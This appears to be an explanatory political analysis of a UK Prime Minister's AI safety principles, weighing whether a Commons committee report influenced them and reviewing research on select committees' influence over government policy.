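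An international agreement would avoid the problem, because a company could not escape its rules by skipping one country. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on this, but that it needs the United States and China to join. Burnham seemed aware of the need for American support. He told the chairs that the labs saw a lack of guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". An agreement that both countries would sign in 2027 is likely to be loose, and might leave the British government facing the same choice about its own law a year later.

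### Whether the principles came from the committee

Byrne was more confident about his committee's part when he posted the exchange online, writing that the report had "set out many of the principles the PM picked up today". The report could have influenced Burnham, who spoke twelve days after it came out. But he had other reasons to act and gave the chairs several of them.

Byrne's question certainly did not prompt Burnham's announcement. Before Byrne spoke, Burnham had told the chair, Dame Meg Hillier, in answer to her first question, that he had "something significant to say about AI". His office published the announcement at 3.14pm and AISI's letter ten minutes later. When Byrne asked about the labs, Burnham said that the intervention came from his talks with them, from AISI and from conversations with other leaders. He did not name the committee's report as a source.

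AISI's advice probably explains why Burnham sounded so much more worried than before. Khan recalled that Burnham had once said he needed persuading to have a Cabinet minister for AI at all. AISI's letter came too late to be the cause, because it was dated Sunday 29 November and Burnham had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before. AISI must have been briefing him for some time, and the letter gave him a statement of AISI's view that he could read out.

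The talks with the companies may have shaped the third principle. The committee asked for independent verification, but Burnham suggested that the experts could be embedded inside the labs. He may have taken the idea from Anthropic, which had announced such an arrangement with METR in October and had kept the right to redact what its evaluators published.

Cyber-attacks explain the principles less well than they explain the day's other announcements. Reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply in November, and the attack on the benefits system had just made the danger clear. But those attacks raised concerns about people using AI as a weapon, while the first three principles are about developers losing control of AI or hiding what they know. The attacks do explain the £500 million in the Budget for testing and cyber defence, and the review of every department's systems. Both measures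 also fit what Narayan had been saying since September, when Ahmed (2026) interviewed him about the risks in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

The G20 presidency best explains the form of the announcement. In September, two months before the committee reported, Burnham had said that AI would be at the top of the agenda. A government preparing to host negotiations needs a short list that other countries can sign, which accounts for the four principles. It also has a reason not to pass a detailed law of its own first, which accounts for the lack of a bill.

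The resemblance to the report is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because transparency, outside checks and human control have been widely accepted in AI policy since at least the Bletchley summit. The evidence would be stronger if Burnham had adopted one of the committee's more distinctive requests, such as a legal definition of acceptable harm or safety evidence before release, but he adopted neither. The report may still have affected the wording of his announcement, since officials had to start thinking about a reply to it. Burnham also chose to make the announcement to the committee chairs rather than in a speech, saying that it "felt right to start it in front of this Committee".

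### What research says about committees' influence

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of the Constitution Unit at University College London, is the best-known attempt to measure committees' influence. They took a sample of the reports that seven Commons committees published between 1997 and 2010, sorted the recommendations by how large a change each would require, and compared them with the government's replies. They then looked for evidence of what the government had done, and interviewed people from both sides, including committee members and officials.

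Although committees cannot order the government to act, governments accepted about 40 per cent of their recommendations, at least in part, and implemented a similar proportion. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for large ones, but about a third of the recommendations for significant changes also succeeded.

The figures can include recommendations that the government accepted because it was already planning to do what the committee asked, and a committee can improve its score by asking for easy things. A count also gives a request for an annual progress report the same weight as a request for a new regulator, unless someone sorts the recommendations by size, which takes judgement. The study's period ended in 2010, the year the Commons began electing committee chairs, so today's committees may do better. However, none of the seven committees was trying to regulate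 a handful of companies based mostly in another country, so committees working on AI may well do worse.

The AI reports fit the general pattern so far. In the Lords debate of November 2024, Baroness Stowell welcomed the fact that ministers had taken up some of her committee's suggestions about the government's register of AI risks, and that the science department had published senior figures' conflicts of interest. These requests were modest and easy for ministers to meet. She was still asking about mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, the largest safety change her committee wanted, and two years later no law required them.

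Russell and Benton thought their figures missed much of what committees do. In a later article they listed eight kinds of influence, and the acceptance of recommendations was only one. Others included drawing attention to a neglected subject, exposing mistakes and "generating fear". They used this last phrase to mean that ministers and officials take more care over decisions they know they may have to defend to a committee.

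The AI inquiries have had some effects that a count of recommendations would miss. In July, Narayan admitted that Britain could not stop a model's release, and in October officials admitted that the government was still undecided. Anyone arguing for a law can now quote both admissions. Companies also say things in public that they otherwise might not. Anthropic's British head, for example, would have had no reason to put in writing that the company broadly agreed with METR if Byrne had not asked for the redacted evidence.

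It is harder to tell whether ministers change policy to prepare for a hearing. Narayan's Commons statement and Imperial College speech came the day before AISI's director and two senior officials were due to appear before the committee. He may have wanted a policy in place for them to defend. But Parliament had only just returned from its autumn break, and he would probably have had to say something that week anyway.

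His answers on AISI's legal status show how hard it is to isolate a committee's influence. In February he saw no reason to change that status, but by July he was open to a statutory footing. Two committees had pressed him on the subject in five months, which may have led him to reconsider. In the same period AISI had tested a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and its findings could have changed his mind on their own.
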